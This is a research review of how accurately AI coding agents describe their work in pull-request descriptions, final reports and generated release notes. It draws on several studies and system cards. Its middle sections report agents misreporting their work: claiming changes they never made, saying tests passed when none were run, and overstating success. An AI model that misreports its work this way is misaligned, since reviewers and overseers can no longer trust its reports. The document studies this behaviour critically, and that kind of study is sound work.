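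Gong and colleagues counted partially aligned PRs as aligned when they calculated these rates, so even a perfect correction would cover only clear mismatches. A description that mentions the timeout but omits the retry could easily count as partially aligned. The researchers warn that the score may miss subtle mismatches and penalize short but accurate descriptions. They also didn't score any human PRs, so the study can't show whether agents describe PRs more or less accurately than people do.

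### False claims, omissions and placeholders

Gong and colleagues next looked at what was wrong with the descriptions. They read another 374 flagged PRs, for a total of 974, of which 432 were partially aligned or misaligned. GPT-5.2 drafted a list of eight kinds of error, and two people revised it and classified the PRs by hand.

The most common problem, found in 45.4% of the 432 cases, was a description that claimed changes the agent had not made. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text. These false claims made up 74.0% of Copilot's cases. Understated scope was the main problem for Cursor (52.8%) and Devin (41.0%), while Codex's cases were mostly either understated scope (41.9%) or placeholder or boilerplate text (39.8%).

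These cases don't show that agents make false claims twice as often as they leave things out. Up to 374 of the 432 were included because the score flagged them, and the score is much better at detecting a missing test file than a sentence missing from the description. Among refactoring PRs, understated scope, such as describing a larger change as a renamed variable, was the most common problem even in this collection, at 40.5%.

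### Were the worst ones just unfinished?

Only 28.3% of flagged PRs were merged, compared with 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine trust in agents. But Copilot produced 234 of the 406 flagged PRs, and only eight of those were merged. Without Copilot, the merge rates are about 62% for flagged PRs and 82% for the others, and the remaining gap comes mainly from Codex. For Cursor, Devin and Claude Code, the differences could be due to chance.

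The way Copilot works offers a simpler explanation for its figures. In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026) explain that when a developer assigns Copilot an issue, it immediately opens a PR and puts a plan with a checklist of steps in the description. It updates the text as it works. In *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found that in 99% of the Copilot PRs they studied that eventually included tests, the commits present at the start didn't change any files.

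If Copilot stops at that stage, or someone closes the PR, the PR is left with a description of planned work and an empty diff. Automatic scoring would count the plan as a false claim. The PR would go unmerged because it contained no changes, not because of its description.

Several details support this explanation:

- Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or "I'm starting to work on it". They presumably saw such PRs in their sample.
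- Haque and colleagues noticed that some PRs labelled "test" in AIDev touched no test files. When they read a sample of these, about a third changed no files at all. Copilot's test PRs also had an especially high rate in Gong and colleagues' study, at 13.7%.
- Flagged PRs received fewer reviews and comments than the others, although the differences were tiny. If reviewers had been arguing over misleading descriptions, one would expect more discussion.

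It is unknown how many of the 234 were empty, and some were probably real errors in finished work. Sessions that fail before doing anything seem rare, at least in later data. Sohail and colleagues found them in only 49 of 7,631 Copilot PRs from August to November 2025. Sessions that stop partway may be more common.

Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, and flagged PRs were still less likely to merge. However, adjusting for the agent mainly accounts for Copilot's lower overall merge rate. It wouldn't remove the effect of a problem concentrated in Copilot's flagged PRs, such as abandoned drafts.

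Pooling PRs from different agents can easily create misleading patterns because the agents' merge rates differ so much. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data on popular Python projects, 90% of Codex's PRs merged, compared with 38% of Devin's. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports a similar case among fixes for slow code, where rejected PRs had longer descriptions overall but not when Copilot, Codex and Devin were each examined separately.

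The figures on delay are even weaker. Among merged PRs, flagged ones took an average of 55.8 hours to merge and the others took 16.0, a difference Gong and colleagues describe as about 40 wasted hours per PR. But their breakdown by agent covers only 112 of the 115 flagged PRs that merged, and those averaged about 34 hours. The other three must therefore have averaged more than 850 hours, or about five weeks. The difference was statistically significant only for Codex. Copilot's flagged PRs merged faster than its others, although only eight were flagged.

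A merge is also poor evidence that a description was accurate. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of the PRs in AIDev's curated subset have no recorded review. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting, but others may have merged a PR without comparing its description with the diff.

### Are agents better or worse than people?

Two studies from January 2026 compared agents' descriptions with human ones. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents did slightly better than people on commit messages and slightly worse on PR descriptions, but Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) found that agents did slightly better on PR descriptions.

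The studies disagree about PR descriptions because they compared them with different things:

| Texts compared | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commit message and a small model's message for the same diff (Pham and Ghaleb) | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PR description and the PR's own commit messages (Pham and Ghaleb) | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| PR description and diff, using CodeBERT (Ogenrwot and Businge) | 0.936 | 0.929 |
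| PR description and diff, using GraphCodeBERT (Ogenrwot and Businge) | 0.825 | 0.782 |

For the first row, Pham and Ghaleb had a version of the model CodeT5 write a message for each diff, then measured how closely the agent's message resembled it. They describe CodeT5's message as a reasonable approximation of what the diff means, though not an ideal one. This method shares the main weakness of older benchmarks because it compares each message with a reference that may be wrong, here written by a model instead of a developer. When Liu and colleagues checked messages from CCT5, a similar small model, by hand, they found that about a fifth were wrong. If CodeT5 misread a change and the agent described it correctly, the agent would get a lower score.

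Pham and Ghaleb also had GPT-4o rate commit messages. The median rating was 4 out of 10 for agents' messages and 2 for people's. GPT-4o used the criteria for a good commit message, so the ratings reflect overall quality rather than accuracy alone.

The second row compares descriptions with commit messages, not with the diff. If a commit message says "add tests" when there are none, a PR description that repeats it will score higher than one that corrects it. Many agent-written PRs have only one commit, so a description can score well by restating a single message. A description that adds useful background, such as the history of the overloaded server, could score lower because the commit messages don't mention it.

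Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents struggle to combine several commits into a coherent summary. A difference of 0.02 on this measure is weak support for that conclusion, though it may be true. They also found that long commit messages best predicted high-scoring descriptions, and took this as a sign that agents rely on individual commits instead of considering the whole PR. But a longer commit message gives the description more text to resemble, which could produce the same result.

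Ogenrwot and Businge compared descriptions with diffs, but only for merged PRs. This leaves out nearly all the flagged Copilot PRs in Gong and colleagues' study, and any abandoned drafts. The restriction makes sense for comparing finished work, but it probably improves the agents' average.

The human PRs aren't a close match for the agents' either. They come from repositories with at least 500 stars, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), the first paper on AIDev. The agents' PRs come from repositories with more than 100 stars. Comparing PRs within the same project would be fairer but isn't always possible. *VeeReview* (2026) tried this and found no suitable human counterpart for 2,194 of its 3,760 agent-written PRs. Some of the "human" descriptions may also be AI-generated, since a person can open a PR and paste in text from a chatbot.

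### Why similar texts can disagree

All four scores in the table use embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and tends to give texts on similar subjects similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It measures how similar the two texts are overall, but it doesn't show whether each statement in one is true of the other.

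A simple version of the calculation uses word counts as the vectors. The true and false messages in the BLEU example, which differ only in "increase" and "decrease", share five of their six words, so their cosine is 5 / (√6 × √6) ≈ 0.83. Learned embeddings also capture meaning, but two sentences about raising and lowering the same timeout still have nearly everything in common.

Ogenrwot and Businge's method can also barely distinguish a change from its reverse, because they removed the plus and minus signs from each diff before comparing it with its description. Without the signs, the shop's diff and its reverse, which would restore the retry and lower the timeout, contain the same lines of code in a slightly different order. The descriptions "Remove the retry" and "Restore the retry" would each get about the same score for both changes, though each is true of only one.

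The agents' high scores are also hard to interpret. Three-quarters of their descriptions scored above 0.91 with CodeBERT, and the lowest score was 0.72. The paper doesn't report how descriptions score when paired with the wrong diff. If those mismatched pairs scored 0.90, an average of 0.936 would be weak evidence that the agents' descriptions match their diffs.

Gong and colleagues ran a more direct test, using an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to find mismatches. The model flagged 60% of all the PRs. In the hand-labelled sample, only 8.3% of the PRs it flagged were misaligned, compared with 7% of the sample as a whole, so choosing PRs at random would have worked almost as well. A larger model might do better than this small one, but the result is a good reason not to treat similarity as accuracy.

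Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their scores may not fully capture factual correctness, so neither study can be used to determine whether agents or people make more false claims in their PRs. The studies do suggest that agents' descriptions are usually about the right subject.

### What about newer agents?

The PRs in these studies date from July 2025 or earlier, and the agents have changed a lot since then. Later versions of AIDev extend the data by only a few months. The version Sohail and colleagues used contains 2.7 million PRs and ends in November 2025.

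Repeating Gong and colleagues' study on the newer data could give a different overall rate even if no agent had changed. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) describes an expanded collection in which Codex's share of the PRs from popular repositories has fallen to about half. Copilot has nearly a third, by Sohail and colleagues' count. If each agent's flagged rate stayed the same, this mix would raise the overall rate from 1.7% to roughly 3%. A rate for a particular agent is more informative, provided it separates finished work from abandoned drafts.

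More recent studies offer some indirect evidence. *Agent or Human?* (October 2026) reports that a typical Claude Code commit message has 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages in the same repositories. The extra length allows more detail but also, as with early ChatGPT's messages, more errors.

*Between the Commits* (September 2026) examined what Claude told a developer while building an entire codebase. Its responses were 94.3% accurate when it reported or verified a fact and 91.1% accurate when it explained how existing code worked, but only 79.4% accurate when it proposed a design fix. Overall, about one response in four or five contained at least one inaccuracy. These were conversational replies about a single project, so the rate may not apply to PR descriptions, which people often write or edit with more care. The rate is still many times higher than 1.7%, probably in part because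 the researchers counted individual inaccuracies that a score based on length, file types and task labels would not detect.

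## Do agents report truthfully the work behind a change?

Coding agents often claim more than their work supports. Researchers compared 435 agent reports with records of the sessions that produced them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Agents seem to exaggerate the results of real work far more often than they invent work. Most of this evidence concerns the messages agents send developers after working on a task, not PR descriptions, though the same agent often writes both.

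### Right about the code, wrong about the work

Suppose an agent makes the online shop's change and writes: "Raise the timeout to 60 seconds and remove the retry. I reproduced the failed requests, all tests pass and orders load faster." The first sentence matches the diff. To check the second, a reviewer would need the command that triggered the failure and its output, the test results, and timings from before and after the change.

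Even when every recorded step succeeded, the agent's conclusion may be wrong. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to GitHub and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a branch in the main repository, while the PR tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the PR hadn't changed.

### A catalogue of admitted errors

Yang and colleagues found their cases through an earlier study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to something an agent had done. The study found 16,118 such episodes. In 22.6% of them, or about 18 per 100 sessions, the agent had misreported its own work. That share grew over time, but the overall rate of problems fell, so misreporting may not have become more common per session.

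Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of these annotations and used sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers had agreed to share. They kept only errors that agents had admitted or corrected when challenged and that they could verify from the records, which left 339 claims. Two researchers independently sorted these into eleven types, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757.

| Category | What the agent got wrong | Claims | Share |
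|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (13.3%) | A number or statistic | 11 | 3.2% |
| | Whether or when it did something, or what that changed | 13 | 3.8% |
| | The result of a check | 21 | 6.2% |
| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | The source of some information | 3 | 0.9% |
| | Which feature, service or other object the work applied to | 13 | 3.8% |
| | Which version contained the work or produced the result | 12 | 3.5% |
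| Overstated success (69.3%) | Whether the work was complete | 110 | 32.4% |
| | Whether the code handled a particular condition | 71 | 20.9% |
| | Whether a finished step or limited check proved that something worked | 56 | 16.5% |
| Faulty technical explanations (12.4%) | The cause of a problem | 25 | 7.4% |
| | A rule about how a tool or program behaves | 17 | 5.0% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims had more than one label.

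In one case of a misreported observation, an agent added four to-do files to a folder that already held six, then reported that there were 14. In another case, of misattributed evidence, an agent said a fix was "already on that PR", but the PR had merged more than an hour before the fix existed.

Agents that overstated their success had often made a real edit. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings. The page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect there. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

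Yang and colleagues give an example of a faulty explanation from an agent investigating missing sound in an app. An earlier assessment had suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the agent presented this as the established cause, although no test had isolated that component.

A session log alone would not expose all of these errors. For instance, a reviewer would notice the search limit only by reading the code that calls the service, which the agent hadn't changed. Checking a claim of success may therefore require reading the rest of the codebase or running the finished program, as well as reading the log.

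Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated what the agent had done or when, and 21 misstated the result of a check. Such errors are probably more common than these counts suggest, because Yang and colleagues found their cases through user complaints. Users will complain if they restart a program and see the same error, but they have little reason to ask whether the agent really ran the tests if the program works.

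Once a user complained, resolving the problem took a median of three user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent activity. Some cases took much longer, which raised the average to nearly 13 minutes.

### From a catalogue to a rate

All 339 claims were errors that somebody noticed and an agent acknowledged, so they don't measure how often agents misreport their work. To estimate a rate, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each where they could. One researcher labeled the reports by comparing them with the session records, and another verified the labels. Of the 435 that were clearly work reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support.

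Sampling error alone would put the true figure between about 33% and 42%. Yang and colleagues caution that their figure describes only the sampled reports and doesn't estimate the rate for the whole collection. They took one report per session, so each report from a long session had a smaller chance of selection. The figure could also be too low because they left some claims unresolved or unexamined.

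The standard was also fairly strict. An agent's claim that a list had "infinite scroll" counted as unfaithful when the user had to press a "Load more" button. So did a claim that went further than the agent's evidence, even if it later turned out to be true. A reader who cares only about serious falsehoods would count fewer than 162 reports.

The errors were concentrated in a minority of reports. The published accuracy figures for the study's automatic detector imply that 484 of 2,356 claims (20.5%) were unfaithful. Sixty-two reports had one unfaithful claim and 43 had two, which accounts for at most 148 of the 484. The other 57 reports with errors had three or more each, so they must contain the remaining 336 at least, an average of about six per report.

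The sessions date from January to April 2026, and most used Claude Code. Other agents, and current models, may have different rates.

### Short reports and false reports

An agent can also leave most of its work out of a report without saying anything untrue. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied the 5,851 sessions in SWE-chat, which contain 355,942 tool calls (individual actions such as reading a file or running a command). In the 5,115 sessions where they could compare the final report with the log, the report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions on average.

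This figure mostly measures brevity. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions could cover no more than

4/59 ≈ 6.8%

even if every claim were true and well chosen. A sentence such as "I read all twelve configuration files" would count as mentioning one action. Few reviewers would want a list of every file an agent opened, but they would want to know about a failed test, and the 9.4% doesn't show how often agents leave those out.

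The researchers also had a language model try to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone. Its average score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The shortness of a report limits this score too. If a report made four claims and the model correctly inferred one action from each, it would score only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) ≈ 0.13 for a log with 59 actions.

Omissions from agents' reports were only weakly related to whether developers later changed or removed the agent's code. In sessions where they did, reports left out about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) proposes a measure closer to a reviewer's needs, which is how well someone can answer questions about the state of a task from the agent's reports, compared with the record of what the agent did.

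Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false, but their method failed validation. A language model had classified 35.3% of claims as unsupported by the log. The researchers tested it by labelling 99 claims by hand without seeing the model's labels. The model had classified 66 of them as supported, while the researchers classified only 36 that way. Because agreement was poor (Cohen's kappa 0.185), they drew no conclusions from the 35.3%, which they regard as a lower bound because the model classified too many claims as supported.

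The hand coding doesn't provide a rate either, because the researchers chose the 99 claims to cover the model's different verdicts. "Unsupported" also included claims that couldn't be confirmed from the log, such as a count of modified files. In clearer cases, one agent reported "All tests pass" after searching test files without running any tests, and another said it had pushed its changes, but the log contained no push.

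Some false reports may describe what an agent planned rather than what it did. An agent might plan to run the tests, skip them, and list them in its report anyway. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). But the comparison used only six broad types of action, and running a test and running a build both counted as "execute", so it can't show how often agents report planned work that they never did.

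### How often do agents skip the tests?

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents on programming tasks. The commands were readable for two of them, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and these two ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps.

An agent that runs tests can still write a misleading report. In the same experiment, a third agent, OpenCode, reported that its one test passed, but its code failed all three hidden tests used to check the work. Even if the agent's statement was true, a reader could easily have taken it as evidence that the code worked.

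*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports tests of 14 agent configurations in small repositories, each with a tempting shortcut that makes a task look finished. In 12 runs each, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. However, a configuration with no failures in 12 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence.

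### Claims about speed

Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 agent-written PRs meant to improve performance with 1,130 human ones. Both groups came from the same set of repositories, with equal numbers from each week up to June 2026. Three language models classified, by majority vote, the evidence each PR gave for the improvement, whether in its description, comments or code.

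| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Offered any evidence of better performance | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| **Of the PRs with evidence:** | | |
| Mainly benchmarks (measurements of performance) | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Mainly reasoning about the code | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| At least one performance figure | 50.9% | 52.4% |

Benchmarks were the main evidence in about 37% of all agent PRs and 46% of all human PRs. The gap closed during the study. Among PRs with evidence, the share of agent PRs that relied mainly on benchmarks rose from 31.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 60.1% a year later. The human share rose from 49.4% to 58.7%, though it showed no clear trend over the whole period.

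About half of the PRs with evidence contained no performance figure that the researchers' program could find. Some may have had figures in screenshots or linked pages, which the program couldn't read. Others relied on reasoning, which doesn't always need a number. If the shop's developer says that removing the retry means sending fewer requests when the server is slow, a reviewer can follow the argument from the diff. But the program also found no figure in a fifth of the PRs that relied mainly on benchmarks. Readers of those PRs may learn that somebody measured the code, but not what the result was.

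PRs could also give a figure for a benefit and leave out the drawback. For example, storing results for reuse can make a program faster but usually takes more memory. Of 96 PRs that used this or a similar technique and reported a gain in speed or data access, only 17 also reported an increase in memory use. Agents and people were about equally likely to report one.

Peng and colleagues didn't rerun any benchmarks or check that the original ones were run. They note that agents may have learned to imitate the way people report benchmarks without measuring any better. The move from reasoning to benchmarks could therefore give reviewers better evidence, but they can verify less of it from the diff.

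### What AI companies measure

AI companies can check their models' reports on a much larger scale, because they have full training records. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, measures "lying about its own work". An automatic classifier looks for training episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what it did. On a shared set of training tasks, it flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1, 0.46% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6.

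These rates are far below the 37% that Yang and colleagues found. Better models can't explain most of the difference, since even Opus 4.6's rate of 0.59% is about 60 times lower. Anthropic designed its classifier to flag only clear-cut contradictions, so it would probably catch an agent that claimed to have run tests it never ran, but not one that described a "Load more" button as infinite scroll. Training tasks also differ from real projects, where an agent may not know which branch a PR tracks or how a page calls a service.

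A different test of the same company's models gave much higher rates. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card from June reported dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. The latter is about 140 times the rate for Sonnet 4.6 in the training data. The June test presumably focused on situations where models are likely to hide problems, so neither figure would be a good estimate of the rate in everyday use. Both measures suggest that newer Claude models misreport their work less often.

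OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That category includes more than false reports, so the drop doesn't show whether Astra describes its work more truthfully.

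## How accurate are generated release notes and changelogs?

Generated release notes miss some changes that belong in them and include others that don't, but nobody seems to have counted how many of their entries are false. In the most direct test, a 2025 tool's notes contained an average of 80% of the changes experts listed. About 29% of the tool's entries matched nothing in the experts' notes, though many of those may have been true but unimportant.

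### Three decisions

Writing release notes means deciding which changes to include, how to group them and how to word them for a particular reader. Suppose the online shop's order code belongs to a library that other shops also use. The next version raises the timeout and removes the retry, renames the function `fetch_orders` to `get_orders`, fixes a bug that showed prices in the wrong currency, and corrects a spelling mistake in a code comment.

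A note for programmers would probably leave out the spelling fix and put the renamed function first, under a heading such as "Breaking changes", with an instruction to call `get_orders` from now on. A note for the shops' customers might mention only the currency bug.

Writing release notes is mostly a matter of deciding what to leave out. *SmartNote* (Daneshyan, He and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that most release notes list only 6% to 26% of the issues a release addresses. Coding agents make a similar choice when they decide whether a change requires new user documentation. *DoGBench* (2026) found that some agents documented an internal change because its name sounded user-facing. Others missed changes that did affect users, sometimes because the existing documentation didn't cover the subject and they assumed it didn't need to.

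### Why a missing entry can be worse than a bad one

A breaking change stops existing users' code from working. For example, if a library renames `fetch_orders` to `get_orders`, every program that still calls `fetch_orders` will fail after the upgrade. If the release notes contain a clumsy entry such as "order fetch fn now get_orders", a programmer can still find it and fix the call. Without an entry, the programmer may learn about the change from a crash.

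Counting entries doesn't show how important the missing ones are. A release note that covers 49 of 50 changes has 98% coverage whether it leaves out a spelling correction or a renamed function.

People often leave information out of release notes too. For *Demystifying Software Release Note Issues on GitHub*, Wu, He and colleagues (2022) read 909 reports and requests about release notes from 722 repositories and found that writers were more likely to omit information than to get it wrong, especially information about breaking changes. The sample exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because users are more likely to complain about a missing breaking change than a missing spelling correction. Still, many tools learn from human notes, so they could learn to leave out the same things.

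The deleted retry is harder to classify. Programs that use the library will still run, but they will fail more often when a request gets lost. Maintainers would disagree about whether that is a breaking change.

### Assembling notes from labels

The simplest tools rely on developers to make these decisions when they commit. In projects that follow Conventional Commits, each message already has a type, and an exclamation mark or a note beginning `BREAKING CHANGE:` identifies a breaking change:

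```text
fix: raise the order-request timeout to 60 seconds
refactor!: rename fetch_orders to get_orders
docs: correct spelling in a comment
```

A program such as Conventional Changelog can select commits by type, sort them under headings and copy their descriptions. It can't list a change that no commit message mentions, but it will repeat any mistake in a message. It also depends on correct labels. If a developer renames a function but forgets the exclamation mark that flags a breaking change, a tool that skips refactoring commits will leave out the rename.

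Many projects don't label their commits, and about 90% of the projects that Daneshyan and colleagues sampled didn't enforce a standard for commit messages. They tried Conventional Changelog on 23 projects and reported that it produced an empty or completely wrong note for about 54% of them. But their results table lists 15 successes, which would make the failure rate 35%.

Some newer systems use the same labels to choose what to give a language model. *LLM-Augmented Release Intelligence* (Bhati, 2026) describes one that writes internal reports for the engineers of a cloud software platform. It discards commits labelled as refactoring, documentation, tests or routine maintenance, typically 40% to 60% of all commits. It then gives a Gemini model the messages and some statistics for at most 50 commits, without the diffs.

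Bhati says the filter is meant to keep anything that might matter, but it would drop an ordinary `refactor:` commit that renamed `fetch_orders`. It also drops commits whose summary contains the word "revert". If one developer adds a feature and another reverts it before the release, the model receives only the first commit, and the report could announce a feature that no longer exists. Bhati did not measure the reports' accuracy or completeness, so how often this happens is unknown.

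### ARENA: reading the code instead

An older tool avoided the need for labels by analysing the code. ARENA, which Moreno, Bavota and colleagues (2016), in *ARENA*, built for Java projects, worked in four steps:

1. It compared the code in successive commits and listed added, deleted, renamed and modified classes and methods, along with changes to libraries and licenses.
2. It selected the most important code changes and described them using templates.
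3. It linked them to issue reports, which could supply the reasons.
4. It arranged everything in a page with sections that readers could expand.

In a test on eight releases, ARENA's notes included an average of 86% of the items in the developers' notes. They also contained much that the developers had left out. For version 4.0.0 of the search library Lucene, the developers' section on backward compatibility listed one deleted class, while ARENA listed 76. Some of those may have been internal classes that no user's program relied on, but programmers could check the list for any they used.

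ARENA would do less well with the retry. Given a Java version of the shop's code, it would report that `fetch_orders` had changed, but would mention the retry only if a linked issue did. Entries without a linked issue also confused some evaluators, who couldn't tell the reason for the change.

### SmartNote, step by step

SmartNote uses a language model, GPT-4o, for most of the writing and smaller models to select and sort the changes:

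1. It collects the commits, diffs and pull requests between two versions.
2. GPT-4o reads the project's description to identify what kind of software it is, and the tool chooses a writing style to suit.
3. Two small models give each commit a category, such as "bug fix", and a significance score.
4. GPT-4o writes an entry for each commit from its message and diff, or one entry for a whole pull request.
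5. The tool merges related entries, removes those with low scores, shortens the text and moves breaking changes and new features towards the top.

GPT-4o reads the diff in step 4, so it could detect the deleted retry even if the commit message didn't mention it. But step 5 could still omit the deletion if its commit has a low score or GPT-4o drops the detail while shortening the note.

The scoring model was trained on which commits developers mentioned in past release notes, so it may reproduce their omissions. Its most influential input was the number of commits in the release. That number may help predict how selective a note will be, but it is the same for every commit in the release, so it can't by itself identify the important ones.

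To evaluate the notes, Daneshyan and colleagues recruited 17 people: ten open-source developers, six researchers and one maintainer of a project in the study. Each person chose up to three projects they knew and rated four notes per project, without knowing which tool had written them. One of the competitors was DeepRelease, an earlier neural tool that summarizes pull requests.

| | SmartNote | Developers' own note | DeepRelease | Conventional Changelog |
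|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness (out of 5) | 4.00 | 3.71 | 3.39 | 2.74 |
| Clarity | 4.06 | 3.81 | 2.97 | 2.71 |
| Conciseness | 3.35 | 3.68 | 3.03 | 2.52 |
| Organization | 4.10 | 3.52 | 3.42 | 2.61 |
| Share of commits mentioned | 81% | 31% | 41% | 13% |

More than 80% of the ratings of SmartNote's release notes were favorable on completeness, clarity and organization, and its average scores were the highest on all three. The SmartNote paper incorrectly describes these percentages as the share of participants who agreed that SmartNote performed best, which would be a stronger result.

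The "clarity" score covered whether a note reflected the changes accurately and understandably, so a high score is some evidence of accuracy. However, the study didn't count errors.

The share of commits mentioned is also hard to interpret. Developers may leave out two-thirds of commits because most of them don't matter to users. SmartNote's notes were more than twice as long as the developers' own, but the 19% of commits they left out could still include a breaking change. SmartNote sometimes cut too much. For an application called Jan, it produced two entries, compared with 16 from Conventional Changelog, and raters preferred other notes.

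### Which input helps most?

Meng, Ren and Visser (2025), in *ReleaseEval*, tested what information a model needs. They collected 94,987 release notes from 3,369 repositories and defined three tasks, each with a different input:

- the commit messages since the previous version
- the commit tree, which lays out the same messages with symbols showing where branches split and merged
- the diffs

They tested two older models, BART and T5, and seven language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The language models they fine-tuned on the dataset scored higher than BART and T5 on all three tasks. All five fine-tuned models got their best BLEU scores with the commit tree and their worst with diffs.

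Three experts also rated 100 notes by one of the fine-tuned models, Ministral-8B. These are its scores:

| Input | BLEU | Completeness (out of 5) | Clarity | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages | 37.4 | 3.83 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Commit tree | 42.8 | 4.02 | 3.68 | 3.47 |
| Diffs | 32.8 | 3.65 | 2.79 | 3.06 |

The tree may help because it shows which commits belonged to the same piece of work, but notes based on it scored only slightly higher in the human ratings than notes based on plain messages. The difference was larger for notes based on diffs, which scored low on clarity. Meng and colleagues attribute the low clarity to repetition, but their definition of clarity also required entries to be correct, so false entries could have contributed.

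A release note with a high BLEU score can still contain many factual errors. In the paper's own example, a note generated from a commit tree scored 66, far above the average, and described nearly all the right changes. Yet all six entries that it shared with the developers' note credited the wrong person. It also named the wrong first-time contributor and gave the version numbers as v8.7.1 to v8.7.2 instead of v8.14.3 to v8.14.4. The model had probably learned that release notes contain such details and made them up.

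These results may be weak evidence about diffs as a source for current models, which can read much longer inputs than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. The developers' notes were also an imperfect standard. When experts rated 1,000 of them, completeness received the lowest average score, 3.85.

### How errors pass upward

Suppose the shop's developer commits the original diff with the message "Raise the order-request timeout from 30 to 60 seconds." A changelog tool that reads only messages can't detect that the diff also deleted the retry, however good its model is. The commit tree doesn't help, because it contains the same message. A pull request or issue would help only if it mentioned the retry.

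A tool that reads the diff can find the retry, but it has to handle far more text than one that reads only commit messages. In ReleaseEval, the average diff has 1,348 tokens, compared with 14 for the average commit message.

False claims in commit messages can also end up in the changelog. A release in ReleaseEval has 14 commits on average. If each message had an independent 5% chance of containing a false claim, a changelog that copied all 14 would have about a 51% chance of containing at least one. Leaving out some commits would lower this risk, but an error that reaches the changelog is harder to catch because many changelog readers will never look at the code.

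SmartNote gives its model both the commit message and the diff, so the model might be able to correct a bad message. There seems to be no published test of which one a model relies on when the two disagree.

### Counting missing and unmatched entries

Guo, Yang and Cai (2025), in *VerLog*, came closest to measuring accuracy. They wrote their own reference notes for 248 releases of 42 Android apps after studying the code, commit messages and documentation. Three authors then judged whether each generated entry described the same change as these notes, even if the wording was completely different.

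The tool VerLog groups changed methods that call one another and sends each group to GPT-4o-mini, along with the commit messages and a description of the app. In one app, developers had added two methods for converting coordinates. These alone wouldn't show what users would notice, but another changed method used them to update the displayed location. Given all three, the model correctly wrote that the app now displayed coordinates in degrees, minutes and seconds.

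In the table, the last column comes from a separate study in which ten experienced Android developers rated notes for ten other apps.

| Method | Main input | Entries that matched the reference | Reference entries found | Accuracy rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerLog | Grouped code changes and messages | 71% | 80% | 3.63 |
| GPT-4o | Code changes and messages | 60% | 67% | 3.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Raw diffs | 25% | 55% | 3.50 |
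| TextRank (selects existing sentences) | Commit messages and PR titles | 36% | 80% | 3.50 |
| GitHub Changelog Generator | Issues and PRs | 17% | 19% | 3.13 |

VerLog outperformed GPT-4o with a smaller model, so preparing the input well seems to matter a great deal. The changes it missed were often outside the program code, such as changes to screen layouts. The results may somewhat overstate VerLog's performance, since the same researchers built the tool, wrote the reference notes and judged the matches.

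Without any code as input, TextRank found as many of the reference entries as VerLog, which suggests that these projects' commit messages and PR titles mentioned most of the important changes. Guo and colleagues had chosen apps with good release notes, and the apps' developers may also have written better commit messages than most. TextRank would probably miss much more in a project with vague messages.

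An entry that didn't match the reference could be false, or it could be a true detail that the researchers had considered too minor to include. The accuracy ratings suggest that many were true. Only a quarter of the entries based on raw diffs matched the reference, but the developers rated such notes almost as accurate as VerLog's. The developers may also have missed some errors. Their preferences followed readability more closely than accuracy or completeness, so a tool could become more popular by writing more readable notes, even if they were no more accurate.

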